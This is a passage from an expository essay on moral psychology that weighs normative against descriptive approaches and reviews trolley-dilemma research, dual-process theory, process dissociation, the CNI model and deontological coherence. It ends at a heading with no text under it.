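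Giving up the word "correct" would not alone prevent this mistake. In *Overselling the case against normativism* (2011), the philosophers Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels rightly point out that a researcher could make it with a purely descriptive theory. If she assumes that slow thinking works by adding up well-being, she will still infer slow thinking from a choice to push, even if she has no opinion on whether pushing is right. Agnosticism removes one source of the mistake, but the underlying problem is an untested assumption about which mental processes lead to which answers.

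Scores can also hide what people are doing. Elqayam and Evans discuss experiments in which people hear that if it snows, the path will be icy. Some participants then hear that it has snowed and validly infer that the path is icy. Others hear that the path is icy and correctly decline to conclude that it has snowed, since something else could have made it icy. Researchers often add both kinds of answer together as "logically correct", although only the first group drew an inference. A total of "utilitarian" answers could combine responses as different as a willingness to push a stranger and a refusal to put one's own child first.

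Elqayam and Evans limit their proposal to basic research. They accept that people who want to improve thinking must have some idea of what better thinking is. For example, therapists have successfully treated problem gamblers by teaching them how probability works, which only makes sense if the gamblers' beliefs about chance were mistaken.

### Is pure description possible?

The journal printed replies from 29 commentators or groups of commentators, and several doubted that psychologists could do without norms. Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford, in *Normative theory in decision making and moral reasoning* (2011), thought moral psychology was the field least suited to this, because moral reasoning consists of asking what one ought to do. It does, but the participants are the ones asking, and a psychologist can report, without agreeing or disagreeing, that someone thinks she ought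 not to push, just as Berger could report that someone believed in miracles.

The philosopher Jeffrey Foss raises a more basic objection in *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011). He argues that psychologists of reasoning study a competence, and that competence is itself a normative notion. We pick out some of the things that happen in a brain as intelligent because they help the organism solve a problem, and to say that they help is to say that they do the organism some good.

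Elqayam and Evans use "competence" differently, in the linguistic sense. A speaker's competence is the set of rules in her head, whether or not a schoolteacher would approve of them. "I don't know nothing" follows the rules of African American Vernacular English, so a linguist describing that dialect has to include it. "Kicked Jack ball the" is not a sentence in the dialect at all, and Elqayam and Evans regard this as a fact about the language, not a value judgment.

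In the same way, a psychologist could describe the moral rules that members of a criminal gang follow, including when they think a killing is justified, and could even say that a new recruit has misunderstood them. The psychologist needn't approve of the rules to do this. Foss is right that "moral competence" often means being good at telling right from wrong, and a psychologist who uses the phrase in that sense has made a moral claim. The agnostic has to take care to keep that sense separate from the descriptive one.

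Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist, argues in *Why rational norms are indispensable* (2011) that we need norms to understand what people are doing. When a remark has several possible meanings, we normally choose the one that makes the most sense, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Hahn thinks psychologists should likewise ask whether some reading of the task would make a surprising answer reasonable. Many apparent errors in experiments have turned out to be sensible answers to a question the experimenter hadn't meant to ask.

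This is good advice, and it would often help the people who refuse to push. Before concluding that they had reasoned badly, a charitable psychologist would ask whether they believed that one man's body could stop a trolley. But the advice doesn't require a true ethical theory. The psychologist can try out a utilitarian reading of someone's answers, then a deontological one, and keep whichever predicts the next answer better. Hahn herself says that choosing a framework to interpret behaviour is not an inference about whether the framework is normatively right. But she does show that an agnostic can't give up every norm. Unless we assume that participants mostly understand the question and mostly avoid contradicting themselves, we can learn very little from their answers.

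Another difficulty is deciding which judgments are moral. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, hold that no simple criterion separates moral claims from other claims about what is permissible, such as those of law, games or manners. Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, goes further and argues that there is currently no uncontroversial, purely descriptive concept of morality, so any researcher who chooses a concept of morality makes ethical or metaethical assumptions (metaethics is the study of what morality is).

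The most promising candidate for a definition of morality based on observation alone came from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. He found that children as young as three or four treat rules about harm, unfairness and rights as binding everywhere, whatever the authorities say, and treat other rules as local conventions. But Jonathan Haidt and others found that people in many cultures also treat rules about loyalty, authority or chastity as binding everywhere, so a definition limited to harm and fairness reflects a Western liberal outlook.

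Hufendiek borrows the term "mixed claim" from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova for an empirical claim in which at least one term depends on a value judgment. "Commuting harms wellbeing" is an example, because researchers have to decide whether wellbeing is happiness, satisfaction with life or something like flourishing. Claims about how morality began are often mixed too. Patricia Churchland traces morality to caring for others, while Philip Kitcher traces it to later discussions among equals about how to live together. They largely agree about what happened but differ over which step made us moral. Hufendiek thinks researchers can't eliminate such assumptions for now, so she asks them to state them openly so that others can dispute them.

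Holyoak and Powell can accept most of this. A sociologist of religion also has to decide whether to count Confucianism as a religion, but can do so without deciding whether Confucius was right. Similarly, a psychologist can study only judgments about harm, or include judgments about chastity, without deciding which of them are correct. Her choice of topic may show what she thinks is important, but it doesn't make anyone's answer wrong. She does need a standard if she says that children become more moral as they grow up, or that one culture has a more developed morality than another, because she is then ranking people's moral views.

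### What philosophers' disagreement shows

Holyoak and Powell's case depends heavily on a contrast between ethics and probability theory that is less sharp than it looks. Elqayam and Evans think the right standard is also in dispute for most tasks in the psychology of reasoning. If ethicists' disagreement is enough to rule out a standard in ethics, we should be agnostic about standards well beyond morality too.

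Elqayam and Over report a good reply to this from the philosopher Vincenzo Crupi and the psychologist Vittorio Girotto, who argue that the apparent disputes about standards of reasoning are really about which norm applies to a particular task, or how to match people's answers to it. In Wason's puzzle, for instance, both sides accept logic and probability theory, but they dispute whether participants are testing a rule strictly or gathering information. But a utilitarian and a deontologist can agree on every detail of the footbridge case, including what the participants thought they were doing, and still disagree about whether to push.

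Disagreement about theories doesn't show that nobody knows anything about ethics. Utilitarians, Kantians and nearly everyone else agree that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A psychologist could say that someone who approved of it was mistaken without first deciding between the theories. This suggests a standard that uses only the verdicts all serious theories share. Such a standard would be an exception to agnosticism, though probably a small one, because psychologists mostly study cases that divide people. People can also agree and be wrong. Aristotle and many later philosophers defended slavery, and a standard based on agreement among thinkers of their time might have counted opposition to it as an error.

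One of the theories may also be true, and some philosophers may have excellent reasons to believe it. But other researchers need to be able to check their results. If a convinced utilitarian uses her theory to count errors, others can't check her count unless they can also see that utilitarianism is right. They can check how many answers departed from utilitarianism, and an agnostic can accept that number.

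In medical ethics, some researchers choose a theory anyway and try to do so openly. Salloch, Wäscher and colleagues (2015), in *The normative background of empirical-ethical research*, developed ways to help staff in a German hospital's cancer department make difficult decisions. They accept that the choice of ethical theory can change the result, but still think researchers should choose one, because relying only on the moral beliefs of the people involved could perpetuate wrongful practices. A hospital, like the designer of a machine, has to act, so it is hard to see how the researchers could have avoided the choice.

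Salloch and colleagues advise choosing a theory for stated reasons, such as whether it suits the problem and the purpose of the study. They think utilitarianism, for example, may miss what matters in caring relationships at the end of life. These are sensible reasons for using a theory as a tool, but they don't show that it is true. Salloch and colleagues also want the theory to fit how the people concerned already think, since otherwise it might not help them. But the better it fits, the less it protects against a practice that everyone in the department wrongly accepts.

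### Standards that need less theory

Many of the commentators took a middle position, which Elqayam and Evans call "soft normativism". On this view, psychologists can use norms within limits, alongside description. In moral psychology, the most promising way to do this is to look for standards that people can accept whatever their ethical theory.

Factual accuracy is the easiest standard to defend. Girotto, in *Undisputed norms and normal errors in human thinking* (2011), mentions an experiment in which people heard a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names and judged that there were more men. They were wrong, and no rival theory of counting would make their answer correct. Moral judgments often rest on factual beliefs that can be wrong in the same way. If someone opposes a vaccine because he wrongly believes it kills more children than the disease does, a utilitarian and a deontologist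 can agree that he has made a mistake.

But the mistake undermines his judgment only if the judgment depended on it. A deontologist who miscounts the people on the track has also made an error, but if she would refuse to push however many there were, correcting it won't change her judgment. And once people have their facts right, they can still disagree. In the footbridge case the facts are given in the story, so the people who fail this standard will mostly be those who don't believe the story, and they may have good reason not to.

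Consistency goes a little further. If a man says that it is always wrong to kill one person to save others, and also that the bystander was right to throw the switch, he has to give up one of these claims. The psychologist doesn't need to know which. That is also the weakness of the standard, because he can become consistent by approving of the push or by condemning the switch. As Baron saw, most people can also easily avoid the charge of inconsistency by giving a reason for treating the cases differently.

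The order in which cases appear should matter no more than the wording of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Imagine a researcher randomly divides another 100 people into two equal groups. Of the 50 who see the switch case first, 40 approve of throwing the switch, compared with 30 of the 50 who see the footbridge case first. If chance doesn't explain the gap, at least a fifth of people must give answers that depend on the order. But the researcher can't tell which people they are, or which order brings out the right answer.

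Order effects aren't always faults, either. People who have just refused to push may notice a similarity between the cases and decide on reflection that throwing the switch is wrong too, because they have learned something from the first case, or think they have. A fairer test would show everyone both cases and then let them revise both answers. If the order still made a difference, it would be much harder to excuse.

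This leads to a more ambitious standard, which is what the person would endorse on reflection. John Rawls described the process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. You start with judgments about particular cases and principles that seem to explain them. Where they conflict, you revise whichever you are less willing to keep, and continue until they fit together. A woman might begin with the principle of always saving the most lives, find that she can't accept pushing the man off the footbridge, and change her principle to forbid using anyone as a means. But in Thomson's loop case, it seems all right to turn the trolley even though the plan works only if the man's body stops it. She then has to change her principle again or change her mind about the loop.

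Rawls built on an idea of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who thought that we justify rules of logic in the same way. Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, in *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories* (2011), use this idea to challenge the ban on inferring "ought" from "is". Whether a person's rules are in reflective equilibrium is a matter of fact. Yet many philosophers would infer from the fact that rules are in reflective equilibrium that they are justified, and would say there is no better way to justify them.

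Buckwalter and Stich aren't persuaded by this inference. They point out that almost any set of rules could in principle be in equilibrium for somebody, so the inference could justify almost anything. Not all moral philosophers accept it either. Singer, for example, denies that a moral theory has to fit our intuitions about cases. Since reflective equilibrium is itself a disputed theory of how to test which moral views are true, an agnostic can't rely on it.

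An agnostic can use ethical theory more modestly, to find out whether people stand by their own answers. Gold, Colman and Pulford give an example from arithmetic. Offered a quick choice between 96 × 69 cents and 87 × 78 cents, most people take the first. When they learn that their choice comes to 6,624 cents and the other to 6,786, they change their minds at once. They recognise their own mistake, so nobody has to impose a standard on them.

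With moral judgments, a psychologist could show people their earlier answers, give them the best arguments on each side and ask again some weeks later. Suppose she does this with the original 100 people, and 30 of the 80 who refused to push now say they should have pushed, while 10 of the 20 who pushed now say they should have refused. By their own later standards, 40 people were wrong the first time. A utilitarian would have counted 80 errors in the first answers, and an absolute deontologist 20. The group would still be divided, with 60 against pushing and 40 in favour, and the psychologist would have no grounds for correcting any of them further.

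Even the figure of 40 would depend on how she ran the study, because different choices about which arguments to show people and how long to give them might lead to different second thoughts. People may also make their own views consistent too easily. According to Holyoak and Powell's own descriptive account, deontological coherence, people adjust their beliefs and values to fit the verdict they are moving towards. Their views will then fit together, but that won't be much evidence that they have thought the matter through.

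Some people with terrible views will pass all of these tests. A man who enjoys cruelty might have his facts right, never contradict himself, give the same answers whatever order the questions come in, and stand by them after years of thought. To say he is wrong, we have to make a moral claim about cruelty, though we hardly need a complete ethical theory to do that.

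## Dilemma experiments that score answers by ethical theory

Psychologists who count "utilitarian" and "deontological" answers in dilemma experiments usually infer from them how participants were thinking or what they care about.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025) write in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that for the counts to support such conclusions, people would have to use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, each kind of reasoning would always have to produce the same answer, and nobody could make a mistake in applying it. If half of a group would throw the switch and half would not, these assumptions imply that half reasoned like utilitarians and half like deontologists. But the group would split in the same way if everyone had guessed. Someone might also refuse for a reason that belongs to neither theory, such as not wanting to get involved.

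Quinlan and Cohen accept that defenders of dual-process theory don't believe such crude assumptions. They object that researchers rely on them anyway, which makes the argument for the theory circular. That seems right, but Quinlan and Cohen go too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable. If people who are distracted remain just as willing to sacrifice the one man, this counts against the theory, however their answers are labeled. Quinlan and Cohen themselves report results of this kind.

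The labels sometimes don't fit the dilemmas. Quinlan and Cohen describe a check in which five professional philosophers reviewed a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's and found that only about half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

### Brain scans and response times

Greene's dual-process theory began with a brain-scanning study, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). Greene and four colleagues scanned two groups of nine people while they considered 60 dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas weren't moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The moral ones were either "personal", like pushing the man off the footbridge or throwing people out of a sinking lifeboat, or "impersonal", like throwing the switch or keeping the money from a lost wallet. In both groups, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were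 more active during the personal dilemmas.

This is evidence that some stories engage people's emotions more than others. It doesn't show that emotion makes people refuse, because the researchers compared kinds of story, not kinds of answer. To connect emotion to the answers, they relied on response times. They expected people who approved of a personal harm to answer slowly, because those people would first have to overcome an emotional reaction. People are similarly slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. The approving answers were slower, as predicted. Greene and his colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive", although Greene later used the research in his case against deontological intuitions.

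The difference in response times turned out to be an artefact. Some of the dilemmas involved a personal harm with no serious utilitarian justification, and nearly everyone rejected these at once. The quick refusals lowered the average time for saying no but barely affected the average for saying yes. When Jonathan McGuire and his colleagues looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, the difference disappeared. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, agreed that they had overturned his interpretation but argued that newer evidence supported the theory without it.

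Some of that evidence came from a second imaging study, which did compare answers. Greene and colleagues (2004) found that regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control were more active when people gave the utilitarian answer to difficult personal dilemmas. This finding supports the theory more directly, but the same regions are active in many other tasks, so their activity is weak evidence that someone is weighing up lives. Quinlan and Cohen point out that activity in a region associated with emotion also predicted utilitarian answers in this study. Greene's team concluded that it would be too simple to link utilitarian judgments only to cognition and the others only to emotion.

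### Distraction and time pressure

Brain scans show only correlations. If slow reasoning produces utilitarian answers, people should give fewer of them when something interferes with their reasoning, and researchers can test this directly.

In 2008, Greene and his colleagues ran an experiment with 82 people. In one of their stories, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless you smother your own crying baby. Some participants had to watch a stream of digits at the same time and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as the theory predicts, but it did not change how many utilitarian answers they gave. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* suggests another explanation for the slowing. Utilitarian answers often depend on the number of lives at stake, so people who have been watching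 digits may stop to check that they have the numbers right. A stream of letters or faces would have been a better distraction.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked people to keep a pattern of dots in mind while they considered a dilemma. Those with a harder pattern were less willing to kill one person to save five, but no less willing to kill one to save 500. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the others 45.3%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and dual-process theory predicts fewer utilitarian answers from the hurried group, not more.

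The best summary so far is Rehren's (2024) meta-analysis, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. It combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, in which researchers distracted people, tired them out, hurried them or encouraged them to think. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of a group approved of a sacrifice, an effect of that size would change that share by two or three percentage points.

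Even this may be an overestimate, because small studies that contradicted the theory seem to be missing from the published literature. When Rehren corrected for this in two ways, the average fell to −0.02 with one and −0.11 with the other. For the dilemmas that Greene considers the best test, those with a personal harm and a real conflict, the average was only 0.05. Studies that had confirmed that their distraction or time pressure worked supported the theory somewhat more, with an average of 0.11.

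The meta-analysis covers people's answers but not their response times, so the slowing that Greene found in 2008 could still be real. Distractions of this kind may also be too weak to stop anyone from comparing one life with five. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that people would give many more utilitarian answers if they thought harder.

In experiments that Quinlan and Cohen describe, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the theory another way, by asking participants for the first answer that came to mind and then for a second answer after they had thought about it. If people reach utilitarian answers by correcting an intuition, they should often start with the deontological answer and switch. They did so in about 11% of cases. In about 74% of cases they gave the utilitarian answer both times, so most people who ended up with the utilitarian answer had started with it.

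### Patients with frontal damage

The evidence that emotion plays a part in refusals is much better, and most of it comes from people with brain damage. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain needed for normal social emotions. The patients had roughly normal intelligence but felt little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The study compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain.

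All the participants considered 50 scenarios. The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal ones. They also agreed on eight personal scenarios in which the harm had no good justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients rejected every one of those harms, so they hadn't lost the ability to tell right from wrong. The groups differed on the other 13 personal scenarios, where the harm would save several people. In each, a larger share of the patients approved of the harm than of either comparison group.

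The odds of a patient approving were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people approved 30% of the time, which is odds of three to seven, the patients would approve about 67% of the time. The difference is large, but Greene overstates it when he describes the patients as making "approximately five times more utilitarian judgments", because he treats odds as if they were frequencies.

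Six patients is a small sample, but other researchers have found similar results. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies, including this one, in which people with injuries to the frontal lobes, or a form of dementia that affects them, were more likely to accept personal harms.

These results support only half of dual-process theory. If people without normal social emotions are more willing to smother the baby, those emotions probably help explain why other people refuse. But the patients didn't necessarily reason more than other people. They may have approved because the idea of killing a baby bothered them less. Koenigs and colleagues asked whether they would do it, rather than whether it would be right, so the patients may have been reporting what they could bring themselves to do.

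Other findings suggest that the patients differ in more than emotion. A review of brain damage studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that they tend to judge an act mainly by its outcome, even when someone has tried to harm a person and failed. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a region people use to imagine scenes, can shift answers in the opposite direction. A theory with one system for emotion and one for reasoning doesn't obviously explain that, and how vividly people picture the killing may matter too.

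### Who gives the utilitarian answer

If brain-damaged patients accept killing because it bothers them less, some healthy people may accept it for the same reason. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave people a set of dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Those who were more willing to choose the utilitarian option scored higher on measures of psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and the feeling that life is meaningless.

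Bartels and Pizarro argued that psychologists who treat utilitarian answers as correct would have to say that the people "least prone to moral errors" also have traits that many would call immoral. The result doesn't show that utilitarianism is false or that most people who would push are psychopaths, and a utilitarian can fairly reply that a callous person may still give the right answer. But then someone can get a high score without any moral insight, so a psychologist who wants to measure how well people judge will have to look at more than their answers.

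Greene cites three studies in which people who enjoyed thinking, reflected more or had better working memory also gave more utilitarian answers. So a high utilitarian score may come from someone who has thought hard about the five lives or from someone who doesn't much mind killing the one man.

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues asked whether people who give utilitarian answers care about what utilitarians care about. Some utilitarians, for example, conclude from the theory's impartiality that we should give most of our income to people in poor countries. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) argues that calling an answer "utilitarian" wrongly suggests such impartial concern.

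*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), by Kahane and colleagues, sums up experiments that compared people's willingness to sacrifice one person with their willingness to donate to the poor abroad, their rejection of favouritism towards compatriots and how far they identified with the whole of humanity. People who were more willing to sacrifice someone showed no more impartial concern than others, and on some measures less. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane adds that people's answers change when the potential victims are relatives or compatriots instead of strangers or foreigners. People are also more willing to kill when it would save their own lives, which fits egoism, a moral view very far from utilitarianism.

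The 2018 paper therefore splits utilitarian attitudes in two and provides a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure each part. Four items concern "instrumental harm", for example that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is the only way to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. Five concern "impartial beneficence", for example that you must sacrifice your own leg if nothing else will save another person's life. A consistent utilitarian would agree with both statements. Someone who agrees only with the first accepts the harm utilitarians would do to others but rejects the sacrifice they would ask of her. Footbridge cases measure at most the attitude to instrumental harm, and Kahane is right that this attitude isn't the core of the theory.

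Answers to imaginary dilemmas may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Dries Bostyn and his colleagues told participants that five mice were about to get a painful but harmless electric shock, and that pressing a button would divert it to a single mouse. When the mice and the shock machine were in the room, 16% of participants let the five be shocked, compared with 34% of those who only read about the choice. Participants' earlier answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did. Bostyn's team thought that those who pressed the button were acting out of real concern for the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen object that the team inferred this motive from the button press itself.

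### Separating two inclinations

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, a person who accepts the utilitarian option has to reject the deontological one. A rise in utilitarian answers could therefore mean that people care more about saving lives or that they care less about doing harm. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation to tell these explanations apart. They added dilemmas in which the harm is worse than whatever it would prevent, so a utilitarian and a deontologist should both refuse to cause it.

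The method gives each person two numbers between 0 and 1. U stands for the strength of the utilitarian inclination and D for the deontological one. It assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. If she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. When the harm doesn't pay, either inclination will make her refuse. When it does pay, only the deontological inclination will. So:

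- rejection rate when the harm doesn't pay = U + (1 − U) × D
- rejection rate when the harm pays = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second rate by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the harms that don't pay and 50% of those that do. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Here she is beside two other imaginary people:

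| Person | Rejects harm that doesn't pay | Rejects harm that pays | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Bill | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Clara | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Bill and Clara both accept 80% of the sacrifices in the ordinary dilemmas, where the harm does more good than damage, so a score based only on those dilemmas would rate them as equally utilitarian. But Bill also accepts 40% of the harms that do more damage than good. Clara is unusually sensitive to what the harm achieves, while benefits affect Bill's answers no more than they affect Anna's. Bill differs from Anna only in being less reluctant to hurt people.

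This improvement addresses Bartels and Pizarro's finding, since a callous person could score high on the conventional measure but have a low U. However, the evidence still doesn't clearly support the claim about slow reasoning. Rehren found 12 studies, with 2,577 participants, that let him check whether interfering with or encouraging reflection changes U. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, again in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

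The numbers also depend on the assumption that people never make mistakes in answering. A utilitarian who has no objection to harm as such but presses the wrong key one time in ten would reject 90% of the harms that don't lead to the better outcome and 10% of those that do. His U would be 0.8, which seems reasonable, but his D would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, so his mistakes would be counted as a fairly strong sense of duty. Quinlan and Cohen make this objection in general terms, and it applies whenever people misread a story or lose concentration.

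### The CNI model

A person may also refuse to push because she would rather not do anything. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to leave things alone, so researchers can't distinguish respect for a norm from a dislike of acting. Process dissociation doesn't solve this problem, because someone who never acts will reject every harm and get a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same scores as a perfect deontologist.

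Gawronski and his colleagues designed the CNI model to deal with this. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. Each dilemma comes in four versions. A moral norm forbids the act in two of them and requires it in the other two, as when a doctor has a duty to treat a patient.

| Version | What the better outcome calls for | What the norm calls for |
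|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | Acting | Not acting |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | Not acting | Not acting |
| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | Acting | Acting |
| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | Not acting | Acting |

As *Beyond Trolleyology* explains, researchers estimate C from how much people's answers change with the balance of benefits and harms, and N from how much they change with the norm. I is the remaining preference for doing nothing. A person who never acts would get a high I and an N of zero, because she does nothing even in the third version, where the outcome and the norm both favor acting.

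*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, which uses the model, reports that people who thought about their reasons before deciding were more sensitive to norms, whereas dual-process theory would lead us to expect more sensitivity to consequences. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, longer deliberation didn't explain this effect. The other results were less consistent. Thinking about reasons affected sensitivity to consequences in only one of the three experiments. It made people more inclined to act in the first experiment and less inclined in the second, and had no effect on that inclination in the third.

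*CAN Algorithm*, which proposes an alternative to the model, points out that 24 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates about an individual. This makes it hard to find out, for instance, whether people with psychopathic traits have a low N or a high C. According to the review *To kill or not to kill*, the developers have since doubled the number of dilemmas to 48 to make the test more suitable for such questions. Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have criticised the theory behind the model, including how it handles deontological rules. Quinlan and Cohen add that the model, like process dissociation, does not allow for people who try to follow a norm or get the best outcome but make a mistake.

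The researchers also have to decide in advance which norm matters in each story and what it requires. If a participant thinks a doctor's first duty is to other patients, she may follow her own norm and still get a low N. A higher N means only that a participant's answers fit the norm the researchers chose.

### Rating each act separately

Elqayam and colleagues avoided the forced choice more simply, by asking people about each option separately. In one of their three stories, an anthropologist named Ben is working with a religious sect in rural America. The sect's beliefs restrict how much fruit and vegetables its members can eat, and many have scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Participants separately rated how right it would be for Ben to get them to eat more fruit and vegetables (the utilitarian option) and to respect their beliefs (the deontological option). They also rated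 how strongly it followed that he "must", "should" or "may" do each.

The researchers predicted that facts undermining the inference from "this will help" to "you should do it" would lower the utilitarian rating but not change the deontological one. In the first experiment, with 95 people, some participants learned that the sect's members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables. These participants rated changing the members' diet as less right, but their ratings of respecting the members' beliefs did not change significantly.

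The second experiment, with 188 people, weakened the link between the act and its outcome. One group read that the sect's staple food was a shellfish that stops the body from absorbing vitamin C, so fruit and vegetables wouldn't be enough. Another group read that the members could get vitamin C from beef liver without breaking any religious rule. A comparison group read that eating more fruit and vegetables was the only cure and would work quickly. The shellfish group rated the utilitarian act lower than the comparison group did. Neither the shellfish nor the liver significantly changed how right people thought it was to respect the sect's beliefs.

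The pattern was not perfect. The effect of the liver on the utilitarian ratings was only borderline after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Contrary to prediction, the shellfish also affected how strongly people thought it followed that Ben "should" respect the sect's beliefs. In both experiments, some participants learned that Ben's professional code required him to respect his informants' beliefs. This lowered the utilitarian ratings, as expected, but in the second experiment it also raised the deontological ones. Elqayam and colleagues suggest that the second experiment's stories drew more attention to the conflict between the two options, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

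The shellfish made little difference to the deontological ratings, which isn't very surprising, since a fact about vitamin C has no obvious bearing on whether one should respect a religion. But a forced choice would have hidden this, because a participant who became less keen on changing the sect's diet would have had to choose respect for its beliefs instead. The researcher would then have recorded one more deontological answer, even though the participant's view of religious respect hadn't changed. The result also counts against Holyoak and Powell's claim that the different influences on moral judgment are always intertwined, at least for judgments like these.

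The new facts changed participants' ratings least for conclusions with "may". Many dilemma experiments ask only whether an act is permissible, and Elqayam and colleagues warn that these experiments could miss effects that would appear if participants were asked what someone should or must do.

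## Experiments that use ethical theory as a vocabulary

Holyoak and Powell call their account of moral judgment deontological coherence. It takes its main concepts from deontology without assuming that deontology is true. On this account, people judge roughly as a moderate deontologist would. They think in terms of rights and duties, give each duty a weight, and adjust their beliefs and values until they fit a verdict.

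### Rights, duties and permissions

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in the early twentieth century that rights and duties come in pairs. If a tenant has a right that her landlord repair the roof, the landlord has a duty to her to repair it. Likewise, the man on the footbridge has a right not to be killed, and everyone else has a duty not to kill him. The holder of a right can often waive it, and then the duty lapses.

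People seem to find these concepts easy to reason with. Few people solve Wason's card puzzle in its original form. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version with the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly turned over the beer and the 16, but none solved a version with letters and numbers.

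Students' familiarity with bars might have helped them, so Patricia Cheng and Holyoak tried a rule with almost no content: to take "action A", one must first satisfy "precondition P". About 60% of participants solved it, compared with about 20% for an arbitrary rule about cards. It seems to be enough for people to recognise that the rule is about permission.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that the answer also depends on which side participants take. They tested the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who took the employee's side mostly looked for people who had worked and got no day off. Those who took the employer's side mostly looked for people who had taken a day off without working. By standard logic only the first choice is correct, but each group was sensibly checking for a breach by the other side.

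These experiments show that people are good at noticing when someone has broken a stated rule. In the footbridge case, nobody has stated a rule, and the duty not to kill conflicts with a duty to help. Holyoak and Powell also need to explain how people settle such conflicts.

### How a verdict settles

They borrow it from computer models of constraint satisfaction. In a timetable, for example, some constraints are hard, such as the rule that a teacher can't be in two rooms at once, and others are soft, such as a preference for mornings. The best timetable satisfies as many soft constraints as it can, giving priority to the important ones. Holyoak and Powell think people treat moral duties as soft constraints. Each idea in the model has a score for how strongly the person accepts it, and links connect ideas that support or oppose each other. The links work in both directions, so a verdict can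 change how strongly the person accepts the considerations that led to it.

A small invented network shows how this works. A woman on the footbridge accepts that she has a duty not to kill the man, with a strength of 0.8, and a duty to save the five, with a strength of 0.4. She is also slightly inclined to believe that his body would stop the trolley, at 0.2. A score of 1 means full acceptance, 0 means no view either way, and −1 means full rejection. She starts with no view on whether to push. Each round then has two steps:

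1. Add the scores for the duty to save and for the belief that the plan will work, subtract the score for the duty not to kill, and halve the result. This is the new score for pushing.
2. Return to the starting scores of the other three ideas. Add half the score for pushing to the two that support it, and subtract half of it from the duty not to kill.

| Idea | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
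|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I should push | 0 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| I have a duty not to kill him | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| I have a duty to save the five | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The plan will work | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the first round she leans only slightly against pushing. That makes the duty not to kill look a little stronger and the other two ideas a little weaker, so she leans further. By the end she is fairly sure that she shouldn't push, and she has also stopped believing that the plan would work, although she has no new information about the trolley.

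Now suppose the man calls out that he is willing to be pushed, and this lowers the starting strength of the duty not to kill him to 0.4. The same steps lead to a final score of +0.40 for pushing. Her confidence that the plan will work also rises from 0.2 to 0.4, even though his consent has no bearing on whether his body would stop a trolley.

This feedback distinguishes the account from ordinary weighing, which leaves the considerations themselves unchanged.

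### Evidence for duties with weights

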